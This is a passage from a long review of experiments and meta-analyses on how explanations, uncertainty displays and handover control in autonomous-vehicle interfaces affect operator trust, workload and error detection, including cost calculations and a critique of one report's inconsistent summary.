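Stowers and colleagues followed up with a similar task but gave every participant the agent's reasoning from the start, so they could test what projections and uncertainty added to an explanation but not what the explanation itself contributed. Their uncertainty statements covered what information the agent lacked and what it had assumed to continue planning. For instance, the agent might have no information on how long a search for a man would take and assume that the vehicles would find him quickly. Such an assumption is useful because the operator can check it. An operator who has just read that the man is hiding in a forest has a specific reason to doubt the plan.

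In an early report on this work, hit rates were lowest with reasoning alone and highest when the display included projections and uncertainty. Bhaskara notes that the report gave no statistics to show whether the differences were reliable. The report also gave no separate correct rejection rates, so it could not confirm Mercado's most important finding, that operators caught more errors.

Participants did not necessarily like the display that helped them most. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) evaluated the interface with an experiment, a focus group and brief "flash" tests. When the display showed uncertainty, performance rose but usability appeared to fall. A design team that chose a display by asking operators which they preferred might well have left the uncertainty out.

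In *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) summarised two of the group's studies and similarly reported that greater transparency could improve performance and support proper trust calibration without adding to workload. Trust rose with transparency only up to a point, and adding information about uncertainty did not raise it further. This is reasonable, because learning about an agent's uncertainty gives a calibrated operator no reason to trust it more.

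### Watching a robot

The laboratory's research on ground robots tested a different part of the argument, whether people absorb the information on a display and whether their trust changes. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) designed displays for the soldiers' small robotic vehicle. After about 45 minutes of training, 45 college students watched the vehicle's icon move along six simulated routes and answered questions about what it was doing. They were never asked to accept or reject a decision, so the experiment has no hit rate or correct rejection rate.

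Each student used one of three displays. The first showed the current state of the vehicle's battery, mechanical parts, sensors and communications. The second also marked zones on the map where shelling, jamming or rough ground might hinder the vehicle, or where conditions would help it. The third added an estimate of the resources the vehicle would have left at the end of the route, and showed uncertain zones more faintly.

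When Boyce and colleagues asked why the vehicle's resources had dropped, the group with the plainest display scored 31%, the group with the zones 86%, and the group with the fullest display 79%. The plainest display did not contain the answer, so the researchers left this question out when they compared all three groups. On four questions that every group could answer from its screen, the average scores were 78%, 78% and 76%. People learned the extra information from the displays that showed it, but they did not understand everything else better.

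On an 11-item questionnaire, the students' average trust score rose from 57.2 to 60.7 in the group with the zones and fell slightly in the other two. The difference in these changes across the three groups was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), but no two groups differed reliably, and a second questionnaire showed no such effect. Boyce and colleagues had predicted that trust would rise with transparency. A year earlier, Chen and colleagues had predicted that trust would follow the agent's reliability, which this experiment did not vary.

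When asked at the end which part of the display they had used or found useful, 12 of the 15 students with the fullest display named the icon for current status and three named the zones. Nobody mentioned the predicted resources or the marks for uncertainty. This is the most awkward result for the argument, because the third premise requires operators to use the grounds that a display offers, and most of these students apparently relied on the simplest item on the screen. Boyce and colleagues considered their groups too small for firm conclusions and said that the experiment would serve better as a pilot.

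Selkowitz and colleagues later tested four versions of a display for the same robot, pausing the simulation to question participants. Bhaskara reports that showing predicted outcomes improved participants' understanding of the robot's reasoning and their ability to anticipate what would happen next. When the display also showed uncertainty, those scores no longer differed reliably from those with plainer displays. Trust also rose when the display showed predictions and fell slightly when it added uncertainty.

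Showing uncertainty helped Mercado's participants catch errors but did little for people watching the robot, perhaps because the tasks differed. Someone choosing between two plans can act on a warning about fog by checking whether Plan A depends on speed, while someone who is only watching has no decision to change and one more item to track. The displays also drew uncertainty differently, so the experiments cannot establish whether the tasks or the displays explain the result.

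### Lower trust and fewer errors

One of the laboratory's results looks more like calibrated trust than a general rise in trust does. In the convoy experiment by Wright and colleagues, participants considered the agent's advice while looking for threats and answering messages. Those who saw the agent's reason for a change of route accepted fewer wrong recommendations than those who saw no reason, and they were no more likely to reject good advice. According to Bhaskara, they also had the lowest average trust score of the three groups, though only slightly lower than the group without reasons.

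Adding the time of the report undid the benefit. Participants who saw both the time and the reason accepted more wrong recommendations than those who saw only the reason, and they trusted the agent more. Participants could not judge the agent's confidence from the time alone, and a supervisor who sees that a weather report is an hour old still has to work out whether an hour matters.

The display with the timestamp had the highest trust scores and scored higher for usability than the display with only a reason. But the group with the lowest trust and the least favourable opinion of its interface made the fewest dangerous mistakes. Still, giving a reason had only a marginal advantage on a combined measure of correct acceptances and correct rejections.

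### Trust from reasons and trust from a track record

An operator can trust a system because it has usually been right or because its workings make sense. Hussein and colleagues studied whether these two sources of trust lead to different behaviour. They had 32 people work with a simulated swarm of drones and varied its reliability and transparency.

In *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*, Eloy, Doherty and colleagues (2022) compare trust built on transparency with trust built mainly on reliability. Both were associated with high reliance and shorter response times, but people handled errors differently. Transparency-based trust increased the number of correct rejections, while reliability-based trust increased reliance and led to fewer rejections overall. Eloy and colleagues warn that reliability-based trust could turn into overtrust or complacency.

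Advocates of transparency argue that reasons help an operator judge the recommendation at hand. A track record supports a general belief about the swarm, such as "it is nearly always right", which applies equally to its next good recommendation and its next bad one. But an operator who trusts the swarm because its reasons have made sense should become doubtful when they stop making sense. In Lee and See's terms, trust based on reasons can be more specific.

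This reading has two problems. The experimenters could set the swarm's reliability and transparency, but they could not assign participants a kind of trust, so other differences between participants may explain part of the link between trust and behaviour. A more reliable swarm also makes fewer errors, which gives operators fewer chances to reject one correctly, so the number of correct rejections could fall even if the rate stayed the same or rose. For example, an operator who catches six of 10 errors makes more correct rejections than one who catches four of five, but at a lower rate.

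Eloy and colleagues had 38 students work in pairs with an agent to place crime-prevention resources on a map of Denver. The agent's reliability and transparency both affected how much the students trusted it, but its explanations did not affect how demanding the students found the work.

### Seventeen experiments sorted by task

Van de Merwe and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed experiments in safety-critical fields published from 2000 to the start of 2021. Of 1,575 articles, 17 met their criteria. The oldest was from 2014, and about half concerned military work. They grouped the experiments by what participants had to do.

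The six experiments in which people responded to proposals gave the most encouraging results. The reviewers credit three of them with improving both the use of correct proposals and the rejection of incorrect ones, and none of those that measured workload found a change. When the reviewers describe the studies individually, however, they report both improvements for one experiment, but only a higher percentage of correct responses or better decision accuracy for two others. Either measure can improve because people accept more correct proposals, even if they don't reject more incorrect ones.

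Other measures in the same group were mixed. With greater transparency, responses were slower in one experiment, faster in two and no different in another. In an air traffic control task, people allowed fewer conflicts between aircraft when transparency was greater. But in one experiment, pilots checked the proposed plans less when the display was more transparent. This saves time if the plan is sound, but if it is wrong, the pilot may have accepted the explanation instead of checking the plan.

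In five experiments, people supervised automation and took over when necessary, and the overall results leaned towards a benefit from transparency. When simulated drones communicated their capabilities, operators reported lower workload and better situation awareness, began evasive manoeuvres sooner and found more of the items they were looking for. Licensed nuclear operators responded faster and detected more problems when control room displays showed what the automation was doing to individual components. This benefit disappeared in an experiment where a single agent ran the whole plant and separate screens showed its activities. Operators using the transparent version there detected fewer deviations and verified less information. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the extra screens may have drawn attention away from the plant.

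In the remaining six experiments, participants only monitored the automation. Two involved self-driving cars, three involved the soldiers' robot, and one involved an automated aircraft flying in formation with a human pilot. The reviewers found no clear relationship between transparency and any of the outcomes, but few of these experiments could have shown a performance benefit because participants had no other task.

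The air taxi supervisor from the first section does all three jobs. The supervisor monitors for most of a flight, occasionally decides whether to accept a diversion the autonomy proposes, and may have to take control in an emergency. The evidence that transparency helps is strongest for decisions about diversions and weakest for monitoring, when the supervisor must notice that something is wrong without being asked for a decision.

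The review also largely leaves open whether transparency calibrates trust, because Van de Merwe and colleagues examined situation awareness, workload and performance but did not include trust as an outcome. Their cautiously positive conclusion supports the idea that transparency helps people work with automation, but it does not establish that calibrated trust is the reason.

### Pooling the numbers

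A narrative review like van de Merwe's describes the direction of the results, while a meta-analysis combines the numbers to estimate the size of an effect. Two meta-analyses from 2023 left different impressions.

*Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) is the broader review, covering 81 studies by Rajabiyazdi's count. Researchers who run uncrewed-vehicle experiments have since cited it as evidence that people use automation more accurately when it is more transparent, without taking longer or finding the task more demanding. Rajabiyazdi describes its statistical claims as partial and says that it did not specify its basis for comparing studies.

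Rajabiyazdi set stricter criteria. An experiment had to assign participants to conditions at random, involve a situation with uncertainty and vulnerability, and include one of several comparisons chosen in advance. Forty-six experiments qualified, and 30 of them measured task performance. Only ten entered the published pool. Some of the others reported too little data to combine, and some did not resemble any other study closely enough.

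The method begins with an effect size for each experiment, Cohen's d, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a moderate one and 0.8 a large one. Rajabiyazdi then averaged the effects under a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect differs from study to study. Each study receives the weight

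w = 1/(v + τ²)

where v is the uncertainty in that study's result (its sampling variance) and τ² is the variance of the true effects across studies. Large, precise experiments count for more, but when the true effects vary widely, the weights become more equal.

The model separates two questions that matter to anyone buying a display: whether transparency helps on average, and whether it will help in a new system. In an invented example, ten experiments have an average effect of 0.30, with a standard error of 0.11, and their true effects have a standard deviation (τ) of 0.30. The 95% confidence interval for the average is roughly 0.08 to 0.52, so transparency helps on average. The prediction interval for a new, comparable experiment is much wider:

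0.30 ± 2.31 × √(0.30² + 0.11²)

or about −0.44 to 1.04. The next display could turn out to be very helpful or quite harmful, even though the average effect is positive.

Unlike the invented pool, the real one did not allow Rajabiyazdi to conclude that the average effect was positive among studies comparable to these ten. This does not show that transparency has no effect, because combining ten varied experiments could hide a modest benefit. But it undercuts the advice to add transparency to any system by default, and Rajabiyazdi found little evidence for transparency as a generalisable design principle.

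Rajabiyazdi's own experiment supports the same conclusion. Twenty-four chemical engineering students used a machine-learning aid to judge whether parts of a hydraulic system needed replacing. They saw a graph of how much weight the aid gave each factor, the aid's decision rules, or both. Rajabiyazdi found no evidence that presenting a rationale improved reliance, trust, performance or workload.

### Why the syntheses disagree

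The three syntheses drew on different studies and addressed different questions. Van de Merwe and colleagues could include an experiment that reported only the direction of an effect, while Rajabiyazdi needed figures to calculate its size. The early report by Stowers and colleagues described rising hit rates but lacked statistics, and such evidence can support a narrative review yet be excluded from a meta-analysis. If studies with striking results are also more likely to be published, a narrative review will give too favourable a picture. Rajabiyazdi had not yet checked for this bias in the pool of ten.

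The measured effect also depends on how much the displays differ. Rajabiyazdi's first comparison was between displays that differed by one type of information. In Mercado's experiment, the correct rejection rate rose by 12 points when the display added reasoning and by another 14 when it added uncertainty, for a total of 26 from the plainest display to the fullest. A meta-analysis of single steps will tend to find smaller effects than one that compares the plainest and fullest displays, even if both draw on the same experiments.

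"Performance" also covers many different measures. In another of the Army laboratory's experiments, Wright and colleagues had participants choose routes for a team of soldiers and a robot, and measured the fuel and battery power they used. Bhaskara reports that participants with the plainest display used the most fuel. Adding reasons reduced fuel use, adding predictions raised it partway back, and battery use did not change reliably. The experiment could count for or against transparency, depending on which resource and which displays an analyst compared. It also did not measure how often people followed right or wrong advice, so none of its results would show whether their reliance was calibrated.

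Accuracy in following advice can hide how many errors an operator catches, which is the result that matters most. In a meta-analysis of accuracy, the more agreeable operator in the first section's example would count as a success, despite catching fewer errors than the operator with the plain display. The same caution applies to a 2025 pooled analysis of one laboratory's vehicle experiments, which favoured fuller displays on accuracy, decision time and workload.

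The original claim is about trust. Of the 46 eligible experiments Rajabiyazdi found, 38 measured trust, more than measured any other outcome. The pooled results did not yet include those 38.

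## The case that explanations make operators agree more, right or wrong

An operator may find the autonomy's reasons plausible at a glance and accept the plan. Advocates of fuller displays expect operators to check those reasons against what they know about the situation, but when operators don't, an explanation can be as persuasive for a bad plan as for a good one. Operators would then accept more wrong advice as well as more right advice, so a display intended to calibrate trust would increase misuse.

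Operators seem to rely more on automation when they can see its reasoning. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues found greater dependence on automation as transparency increased. Greater dependence is not a problem in itself, because an operator who has been rejecting good plans should depend on the autonomy more. Sargent and colleagues also found that accuracy improved, including when the automation failed. The worry is justified only if operators also agree more with wrong recommendations.

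### How reasons could take the place of checking

People sometimes use an automated aid's advice as a substitute for examining the evidence, which psychologists call automation bias. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) connects this bias with two general ideas about attention, that people prefer to spend as little mental effort as they can and that they look closely at information only when they expect it to be worth the effort. When the autonomy is usually right, checking its advice rarely changes anything. A list of reasons may make checking seem even less worthwhile, because a planner that displays the storms, winds and fuel it has taken into account appears to have already done the operator's checking.

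The fuller display in the vehicle experiments at the University of Western Australia shows how this could happen. Three bar graphs compare the two vehicles on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover them. Shorter bars are better, and a green border marks the vehicle the Recommender rates higher on each measure. Symbols above the bars show the hazards the Recommender took into account and how much each one added or subtracted.

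Suppose the map shows that bad weather will delay a boat by 14 minutes, but the Recommender adds only 10. The boat's bar will be too short, and the green border may be around the wrong vehicle. A participant who looks only at the borders will see support for choosing the boat. To find the mistake, the participant has to compare the number on the graph with the number on the map. If the Recommender left the weather out altogether, the participant has to notice that a symbol is missing. The display contains everything needed to catch the error, but its most conspicuous parts support the wrong choice.

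The experimenters also planted harmless errors in 10% of the correct recommendations, so that participants who spotted an error had to work out whether it was large enough to matter. A participant who accepted a wrong plan may therefore have failed to look, looked and missed the error, or found it and judged it harmless. The correct rejection rate does not distinguish between these, and only the first fits the idea that people use the reasons as a substitute for checking.

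### Results from the vehicle experiments

The most worrying result comes from an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, *Effect of automation transparency in the management of multiple unmanned vehicles* (2021). According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, greater transparency increased their participants' bias towards the automation's advice, lowered their correct rejection rates and reduced their sensitivity. The drop in sensitivity matters most, because it means that participants became worse at telling right advice from wrong, as well as readier to agree, even though the display gave them more information.

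Two later experiments had better results. In one, published by Tatasciore and colleagues in 2023, some participants did a second, unautomated task while they chose vehicles. In the other, reported in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (Tatasciore and Loft, 2024), participants had either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision. Sensitivity rose with the fuller display in both experiments, mainly because participants accepted more right advice and less because they caught more wrong advice. Their bias towards agreeing also grew. Participants rated the system as more trustworthy with the fuller display in the 2024 experiment but not in the 2023 one, so people can agree more often without reporting more trust.

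Neither experiment suggests that a more transparent display protects operators when conditions get harder. With only 12 seconds to decide, Tatasciore and Loft's participants used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload, and greater transparency did not offset either effect. It also did not offset the negative effect of the second task in the 2023 experiment. A supervisor who has to check a diversion while answering a radio call about another aircraft faces both time pressure and a second task.

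Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found the same pattern when they pooled six of the laboratory's experiments, including two new ones in which the fuller display had not reliably raised sensitivity. On average, the fuller display increased hit rates, sensitivity and the bias towards agreeing, but not correct rejection rates. In the first of the new experiments, 73 students used a Recommender that was right 80% of the time. They accepted 88% of right recommendations with the plainer display and 92% with the fuller one, and their bias towards agreeing grew (c moved from −0.30 to −0.48). Their correct rejection rate was slightly lower with the fuller display, though the difference could have been chance.

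After the experiment with 131 students, these researchers concluded that the results strongly supported transparency as a design principle. They worry, however, that participants do not make full use of the information. The six experiments share a laboratory, a task and a mostly student participant pool, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent results would be.

Other results are less uniform. Mercado's participants caught more errors each time the display gained information. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (2023), people used an automated aid that was right 87% of the time. An explanation raised their average trust from 5.03 to 5.49 on a seven-point scale but did not detectably change how often they followed the aid, either overall or when it was wrong. They followed wrong advice 71% of the time.

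### Whether people check less

*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) provides more direct evidence about checking. Participants could verify the advice with a calculator, but were charged a small amount of money to use it. Those with the more transparent display verified the advice less than those with the less transparent one. Their decisions were no more accurate, and their workload was no different.

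Loft and colleagues count the reduction in checking as a benefit because participants saved effort without making less accurate decisions. The reduction looks less beneficial for an aircraft supervisor, because the calculator offered a separate check, while the display showed output from the same software that gave the advice. If that software had a hidden fault, operators who relied on the display would be the least likely to discover it. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe a similar drop in checking among the pilots who assessed diversions.

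Participants in the experiment by Loft and colleagues also verified more often and rejected more wrong advice when a wrong choice would cost more money. This suggests that they could have caught more errors in the low-stakes missions with more effort. The finding may not be reliable, though, because Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues later used the same kind of incentive and found no effect on accuracy.

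The other evidence comes from *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025), which separated the explanation from the recommendation. In the study, 142 students chose vehicles in 120 missions, half with a recommendation and half without. Two of the three groups also saw the system's calculations, which sometimes contained errors. After each choice, these students had three seconds to say whether the calculations were accurate. They were right 94% of the time without a recommendation and 93% with one. Gegoff and colleagues take this as a sign that people scrutinise information less closely when it comes with advice.

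The difference is statistically reliable but amounts to about one judgement in 100. The experiment may understate it, because the students knew they would be asked about accuracy after each decision and so had a reason to check every time. Nobody asks working supervisors that question after each decision. Removing the recommendation would not solve the problem, because students chose the right vehicle more often with one (89%) than without one (85%), and the calculations improved their choices only when a recommendation accompanied them.

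None of this evidence directly shows that operators see that reasons are given but do not check them. Gegoff and colleagues suggest testing this by tracking participants' eyes or hiding each item until the participant uncovers it. If people who accept wrong plans seldom look at the faulty number, the proposed mechanism is probably right. If they look at it and accept the plan anyway, designers need to make errors easier to recognise, and urging operators to be more vigilant would achieve little.

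### Auditing drone intrusion alerts

An August 2026 experiment from outside the Australian laboratory recorded people's opinions before and after they saw an explanation. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) used software that checks a drone's network traffic and motion for signs of an attack, such as forged signals or a flood of messages that blocks communication. They divided 57 people with some experience of AI or machine learning into three equal groups.

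All participants audited the same 20 alerts after the event. The system's verdict was right on 14 and wrong on six. The researchers chose the alerts so that the system sometimes showed high confidence when it was wrong and low confidence when it was right, which meant participants could not rely on its confidence to judge whether a verdict was correct.

The first group saw only the verdict. The second had a dashboard with four tools, which showed:

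- how much each measurement had contributed to the verdict
- how the chance of an attack generally varied with a measurement
- what minimal change to the data would have produced a different verdict
- what the system would conclude if the participant altered a value

The third group typed questions to an assistant built on Llama, Meta's language model. The assistant ran the same four kinds of analysis and summarised the results in prose, so the two explanation groups could use the same evidence in different forms.

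Participants recorded a decision before and after using their interface, which allowed Nguyen and colleagues to calculate two measures of appropriate reliance, each scored from 0 to 1. Appropriate reliance on the AI is how often a participant switched to the system's answer when the participant was wrong at first and the system was right. Appropriate self-reliance is how often a participant kept their answer when they were right at first and the system was wrong. An ideal auditor would score 1 on both, while one who always deferred to the system would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second.

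| Measure | No explanation | Dashboard | Conversational assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the system | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance on the AI | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Appropriate self-reliance | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Right verdicts accepted, of 14 (derived) | 10.6 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Wrong verdicts accepted, of 6 (derived) | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.8 |

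The last two rows are calculated from agreement and accuracy, assuming participants could only accept or reject each verdict. If someone accepts h right verdicts and f wrong ones, agreement is (h + f)/20 and accuracy is (h + 6 − f)/20. Solving these two equations gives h and f.

Both kinds of explanation made people more accurate, but an auditor who accepted every verdict without reading it would have scored 0.70. The group without explanations scored lower than that, the group with the assistant scored about the same, and the group with the dashboard scored slightly higher. By the derived figures, the dashboard's entire benefit came from users accepting about 2.4 more correct verdicts each than the group without explanations. Assistant users had the same increase, but they also accepted about 0.6 more wrong verdicts each.

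The fall in self-reliance is more striking. When their initial answer was right and the system was wrong, participants with the assistant kept their answer only 11% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent prose turns scattered anomalies into a coherent story and makes the uncertainty less noticeable, while a dashboard shows more of the raw data. The fall was hardly visible in the questionnaires, where participants rated the assistant as somewhat more useful than the dashboard (4.10 against 3.90) and trusted the two almost equally (4.23 against 4.20).

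The dashboard group's lower self-reliance seems at odds with the unchanged number of wrong verdicts it accepted. Some participants may have first agreed with a wrong verdict, then found its flaw on the dashboard and rejected it. These corrections prevent errors, but the self-reliance measure excludes them because the participants did not start out right. The groups may also have differed in their first answers. Each person could contribute at most six alerts to the measure, and individual scores varied widely.

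Nguyen and colleagues found reliable differences across the three groups, but they did not report separate tests of the dashboard against the assistant. The difference in accuracy between those two, 0.74 versus 0.71, could easily be due to chance.

The participants were auditors rather than aircraft operators, so they did not have to divide their attention among several drones or act before a situation got worse. A drone supervisor with less time might check even less, or might know the aircraft well enough to notice when a plausible explanation is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues propose making operators slower to agree when the system is unsure, for example by requiring them to match its claim to a specific chart before confirming a response. This may work better in an audit than in a landing decision with fuel running low.

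### When more agreement is worth having

Supporters of transparency can fairly answer much of this by pointing out that most advice from a competent system is right, so an operator who agrees more often will usually make more good decisions. The auditors without explanations agreed too little, and would have done better by accepting all the advice.

The reply works as long as the two kinds of mistake are about equally harmful. In the first section's invented example, the more agreeable operator accepted eight more right recommendations and five more wrong ones than the operator with the plain display. The table shows the total harm from each operator's mistakes over 100 recommendations as the harm from accepting a wrong one rises. Rejecting a right recommendation counts as one unit of harm.

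| Cost of accepting one bad plan | Operator with plain display | More agreeable operator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 22 |
| 1.6 | 31 | 31 |
| 10 | 115 | 157 |
| 100 | 1,015 | 1,507 |

The two operators' mistakes do equal harm overall when accepting a bad plan is 1.6 times as harmful as rejecting a good one, because the eight wrong rejections avoided then offset the five wrong acceptances added (8 × 1 = 5 × 1.6). Above that ratio, the extra agreement does more harm than good.

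More generally, let p be the share of advice that is right, h the rise in the share of right advice accepted, and f the rise in the share of wrong advice accepted. The break-even cost ratio is

R = p·h / ((1 − p)·f)

The agreeable operator's h is 8/75 and f is 5/25. If both stayed the same as the autonomy improved, the break-even ratio would rise from 1.6 at 75% reliability to about 53 at 99% and about 530 at 99.9%. Agreement becomes safer as errors become rarer, as long as operators do not become worse at catching them.

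Suppose that for the cargo aircraft, rejecting a good diversion wastes $1,000 in fuel and delay, while accepting a bad one destroys a $10 million aircraft one time in 100 and otherwise does no harm. Accepting a bad diversion then costs $100,000 on average, 100 times the cost of rejecting a good one. A display that made operators agree this much more would do net harm if the autonomy were 99% reliable and net good if it were 99.9% reliable. With passengers on board, the ratio would be far higher.

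The costs also determine how far an operator should lean towards agreeing. In the signal detection model, the threshold that minimises the total cost is

c = ln[(1 − p)R / p] / d′

where ln is the natural logarithm and R is now the actual cost of accepting a bad plan relative to rejecting a good one. Take an operator with a d′ of 1.57 and advice that is right 75% of the time. If both mistakes cost the same, the best c is about −0.70, a clear leaning towards acceptance. At a ratio of three to one it is zero, and at ten to one it is about 0.77, so the operator should lean towards rejecting. A growing bias towards agreement may therefore be sensible in an experiment that scores both mistakes equally, but the same habit could be dangerous in a control room.

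A display that raises hit rates without lowering correct rejection rates passes this test, however much worse one kind of error is than the other. Most of the Australian results seem to fit this pattern. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, found hit rates of 94% with a fuller display and 88% with a plainer one, while correct rejections did not change reliably. But a small loss is hard to detect. If the correct rejection rate fell by two points, a participant who saw 25 wrong recommendations would miss, on average, only half an extra error over the whole session. Even if the hit rate rose by six points and advice was right nine times in ten, that loss would make the display harmful overall if accepting a bad plan were more than 27 times as bad as rejecting a good one.

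## The case for showing less and leaving the choice to the operator

Even an accurate explanation takes time to read, and an operator who is reading about one aircraft is not watching the others. Some researchers therefore argue for plainer screens that show the autonomy's reasoning only when it is useful or the operator asks for it. They also argue that the operator should decide when control passes between person and machine. These proposals are separate, because a control station could show its reasoning all the time and still leave every handover to the operator, or hide its reasoning and take control without the operator's approval.

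Supporters and critics of fuller displays disagree about whether a panel saves more attention than it uses. Supporters expect it to, because an operator who can see why the autonomy acted doesn't have to work out the reason or keep checking. Critics reply that the panel is one more thing to scan. Both effects are plausible, and the balance probably depends on how busy the operator is. A supervisor who has time to read a paragraph about fuel while three aircraft are in steady cruise may not have time for a sentence while handling two emergencies.

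*Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports a warning from Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior US Air Force acquisition official, about Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly as wingmen to crewed fighters. Once the Air Force connects all the sensors, Cropsey said on 1 December, "we risk drowning people in the data". Past proposals have ranged from three to eight drones per crewed fighter, and the pilot controlling them would also have to fly the fighter. Cropsey's model for a good interface was a phone, which is complex inside but simple to use.

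Cropsey's warning is good evidence that the Air Force worries about overload, but it does not show that transparency panels cause it. Cropsey gave no measurements and was talking about sensor data in general, not explanations of what the drones' software is doing. The reviews of transparency experiments mostly found no increase in workload.

### Army aviators and an extra panel

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested both proposals together in an experiment reported in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, November 2025). Twenty-four rated Army aviators, with an average of about 2,590 flight hours, worked through four ten-minute sessions on a desktop simulator. They had to do four jobs at once: put out warning lights, retune radios when they heard their call sign, hold a drifting circle on a target with a joystick, and pump fuel between tanks.

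Software could take over any of the four jobs. It estimated the pilot's workload by modeling how much the current tasks interfered with one another. When the estimate rose above an upper threshold, the software picked the job whose removal should help most. When the estimate fell below a lower threshold, it picked a job to hand back.

In the voluntary sessions, a switch changed colour to suggest a handover and the pilot decided whether to make it. In the forced sessions, the software made the handover itself and the pilot could not prevent or undo it. Half the sessions of each kind also had a "transparent" panel showing the workload estimate and the thresholds, while the "opaque" half had only the switches. Every pilot completed all four combinations, in an order that varied between pilots.

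Vogl and colleagues predicted that the panel would lower workload, improve situation awareness and raise trust. According to their summary, the panel raised workload, pilots had better comprehension and projection with opaque displays, and transparency had no reliable effect on trust (p = 0.098). They recommend that Army aviation use opaque displays with voluntary handovers by default and reserve explanations for training, quieter phases of flight or moments when the pilot asks.

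Unlike the displays in most transparency experiments, the panel explained the software's estimate of the pilot's own state, which is close to what Lyons called the human state model, and gave no reasons for a route or a choice of vehicle. It also had controls that let pilots adjust, to some extent, how the software made decisions. The comparison therefore changed both how much pilots saw and how much they had to operate, so any extra workload or benefit could have come from the controls.

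### A summary at odds with the results

More seriously, the averages in the results table contradict much of the summary. Vogl and colleagues put a minus sign in front of scores where a high value is good, so that higher numbers always mean higher workload. For example, a multitasking score of 0.62 appears as −0.62. The table below removes the minus signs and averages the voluntary and forced sessions.

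| Measure | Opaque | Transparent | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.63 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Warning-light score (higher is better) | 65.2 | 67.5 | Yes |
| Workload rating after the session (0–100) | 61.4 | 61.0 | No |
| Workload rating during the session (1–10) | 5.2 | 5.3 | No |
| Comprehension questions (0–1, higher is better) | 0.78 | 0.70 | Yes |
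| Projection questions (0–1, higher is better) | 0.29 | 0.63 | Yes |

The displays differed reliably on only two of ten workload measures, multitasking and the warning lights. The summary describes both as worse with the transparent panel, but the averages for both were better. Pilots rated their own workload nearly the same with either display. Their pupils, which widen with mental effort, widened less with the transparent panel (5.6% against 9.3%), but that difference was not reliable. A test of all the workload measures together found an effect of transparency (p = 0.002), but this kind of test cannot show which display was better.

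The summary is partly right about situation awareness. Pilots answered comprehension questions better with the opaque display, but their projection scores, which measured how well they anticipated what would happen next, were more than twice as high with the transparent one.

The mistake may lie in how Vogl and colleagues interpreted another part of their analysis. They calculated the weighted combination of situation awareness measures that best separated the two displays. They concluded that opacity improved both comprehension and projection because opaque sessions scored higher on this combination. But projection has a negative weight in it (−2.03), so a high score goes with poor projection, just as the averages indicate. They seem to have misread the direction of the workload combination too, although a data labelling error could also explain the conflict.

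The report does not resolve the discrepancy between its summary and its averages. The discussion repeats the summary's claims, but the conclusion lists "supporting projection" as a benefit of transparency. Without a correction or the raw data, the study cannot support the claim that a transparent panel raises workload. If the averages are correct, pilots with the panel were better at multitasking and anticipating events, but understood the current situation somewhat less well.

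### Who decides when control changes hands

The findings on handovers are more reliable because the averages match the summary. Comprehension scores averaged 0.84 with voluntary handovers and 0.64 with forced ones, and scores on the radio task were 69 and 44. The best radio scores came from voluntary handovers with the transparent panel (77, against 62 with the opaque display). Vogl and colleagues recommend a different combination, but the difference between the displays did not reach statistical significance. Pilots were somewhat worse at answering questions about what was on the screen at that moment when handovers were voluntary, scoring 0.56 against 0.64 with forced handovers.

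Part of the gain in comprehension may come from pilots remembering their own choices. One sample question asked which tasks had been automated at any point in the previous round, which is easier to answer for a pilot who turned the automation on and off. Remembering this is still useful, since a supervisor needs to know which tasks are theirs, but it is narrower than understanding what the automation is doing.

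The evidence that voluntary handovers improved trust calibration is much weaker. Trust measures as a group differed between voluntary and forced sessions (p = 0.002), but the only one that differed reliably by itself was the share of viewing time pilots spent on the fuel task while it was automated, which was about 13% in voluntary sessions and about 26% in forced ones. Their questionnaire answers and the share of time they left tasks to the automation did not differ reliably.

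Vogl and colleagues treat pilots' looking less at automated tasks as a sign of well-placed trust. But they kept the automation's performance at about 80% on three tasks and 85% on the joystick task throughout, so they could not observe whether trust rose and fell with its capability. They chose those levels to resemble a novice, or someone slightly better. A pilot who stops watching automation that manages fuel at a novice's level may be trusting it too much. In the voluntary sessions, pilots also chose which tasks to automate, and presumably chose those they were happy not to watch.

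An autonomous system that waits for permission cannot help if the operator is incapacitated or a collision is seconds away. Each request also adds a decision for an operator who may already be overloaded. Vogl and colleagues would reserve forced takeovers for emergencies, provided that the system clearly justifies each one and gives the pilot a quick way to retake control. Even an otherwise opaque display would then have to explain an emergency takeover.

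Software can also do something between asking permission and taking control. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) summarise a well-known scale of automation that includes a step where the person has a limited time to veto an action before the software carries it out. A designer who sets a time limit must also choose what happens if nobody answers. In their convoy experiments, participants had 15 seconds to acknowledge a suggested change of route. If they didn't, the convoy would have stayed on its original route. For a cargo aircraft heading into thunderstorms, continuing as planned could be the most dangerous default.

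### RoboLeader and the amount of reasoning

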